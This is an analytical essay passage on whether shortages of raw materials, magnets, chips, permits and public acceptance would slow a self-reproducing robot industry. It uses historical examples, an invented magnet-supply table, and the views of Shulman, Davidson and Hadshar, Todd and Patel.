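History supports the view that shortages of raw materials end. When fighting in Zaire disrupted the cobalt supply in 1978, the price soared, and manufacturers recycled more of the metal and switched to magnets without it. After China cut its rare-earth exports in 2010, prices rose about tenfold, then collapsed as buyers redesigned their products and other mines opened. In 1980, the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that five metals would be cheaper by 1990. All five were, after adjusting for inflation, though Ehrlich would have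 won in many other decades.

These adjustments took years, so the same history is less encouraging about speed. An economy that grows 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, so a mine that takes 15 years to open is ready before the economy has doubled. If industry doubled every year, it would be about 33,000 times as large by the time the mine opened. Recycling would hardly help. If robots last five years and production doubles annually, the robots that wear out this year were built when production was one thirty-second of its current level. Recycling them completely would supply about 3% of the material needed for new robots.

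### One slow input

Once a self-reproducing industry has used up any spare supply, it can grow no faster than its slowest-growing essential input. In this invented example, robot factories can double their capacity every year, but every robot needs magnets. The magnet supply is at first enough for four million robots and grows only 15% a year. The figures are in millions of robots.

| Year | Factories could make | Magnets allow | Robots made | Robots made if magnets per robot halve from year 3 |
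|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 5.3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 14 |
| 5 | 32 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 16 |

Robot production doubles every year for the first two years. Then a shortage of magnets lengthens the doubling time to five years, although the factories work as well as before. Halving the magnets in each robot doubles production once but does not restore the growth rate. To keep doubling production every year, designers would have to cut the magnets per robot by over 40% every year or find a motor that works without them. Such motors exist, but they tend to be heavier for the same strength.

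Davidson and Hadshar warn that their forecast uses cost curves for robots, and that a factory or machine whose cost falls more slowly could hold everything back if nothing could replace it. Their estimate of the doubling time is an average over all of manufacturing, which hides the slowest parts.

Even an input that takes three years to build can double every year if companies start early enough, but they have to build for eight times today's demand. They would always have seven times as much capacity under construction as in operation. An industry that was sure of future demand might do that, but chipmakers in 2026 were reluctant to plan for far less, and investors would have to finance all the new capacity before it earned anything.

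### Permission to build

Rules about land, safety and pollution slow construction in most rich countries. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman agreed that these rules are costly. In New York and San Francisco, limits on building have pushed home prices to several times the cost of construction. But he does not expect such rules to stop explosive growth, because some governments would welcome it. China and Dubai have built whole cities quickly, and a country that allowed robot factories could become many times richer than one that did not. It might also gain a military advantage, which would put pressure on other countries to follow. AI could also help by handling paperwork and advising officials.

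His argument works best for things that one country can do alone. A government can offer land and permits, but a haven that wants advanced chips also needs ASML's machines, TSMC's experience and metals from several continents. Those suppliers' governments can block sales, as the United States and its allies already do with some chip equipment for China. Until robots can reproduce the entire supply chain in one place, a few countries acting together could slow everyone else down.

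Shulman also responds to people who find the scale absurd. He argues that hunter-gatherers would have thought the same of an economy that makes thousands of times as much as theirs, and that a larger workforce can build correspondingly more, including power plants, without more effort per worker. This is reasonable about the number of workers, but it does not show that people would agree to live among what the robots build. Robots need land for mines and solar panels, and they would soon be building where people live or want wilderness.

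People might also refuse robots earlier. Todd thinks a strong backlash could bar robots from many kinds of work, and that in some fields they will have to outperform humans before they are accepted, as self-driving cars do. Davidson and Hadshar say that none of their stages is inevitable, because people could decide to stop at any of them. Their doubling times therefore describe what would be technically possible with strong incentives, without accounting for political choices.

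### Which shortage comes first

Shulman and Forethought agree on the rough order of limits: human manual labor, then robots and the factories that make them, and finally energy. For Shulman, the last limit on Earth is how much heat the planet can shed. Davidson and Hadshar expect energy to be the lasting limit and treat materials as a temporary obstacle. Dylan Patel, looking at the nearer future, expects chips to be scarce into the 2030s, with land and energy as the next limits.

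Materials would probably become a limit earlier than Forethought suggests. Managers can redirect workers in weeks or months and convert a factory in less than a year. A new factory takes a year or two, and a new mine usually takes much longer. The faster an industry doubles, the more it depends on the inputs that take longest to expand. If it doubled every year, mines and refineries would limit its growth long before it ran out of sunlight. Most energy shortages before then would be shortages of equipment, such as transformers, turbines and solar panels, so they would also depend on the supply of labour and materials.

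Robot production could cause a second chip shortage. Each robot needs a processor, and making a billion robots a year would take about as many processors as the world's smartphone production does now. If robots needed larger processors, they would compete with data centres for the same wafers. A robot industry on the scale Shulman describes would therefore have to wait for new fabs, unless AI companies gave up some of their supply.
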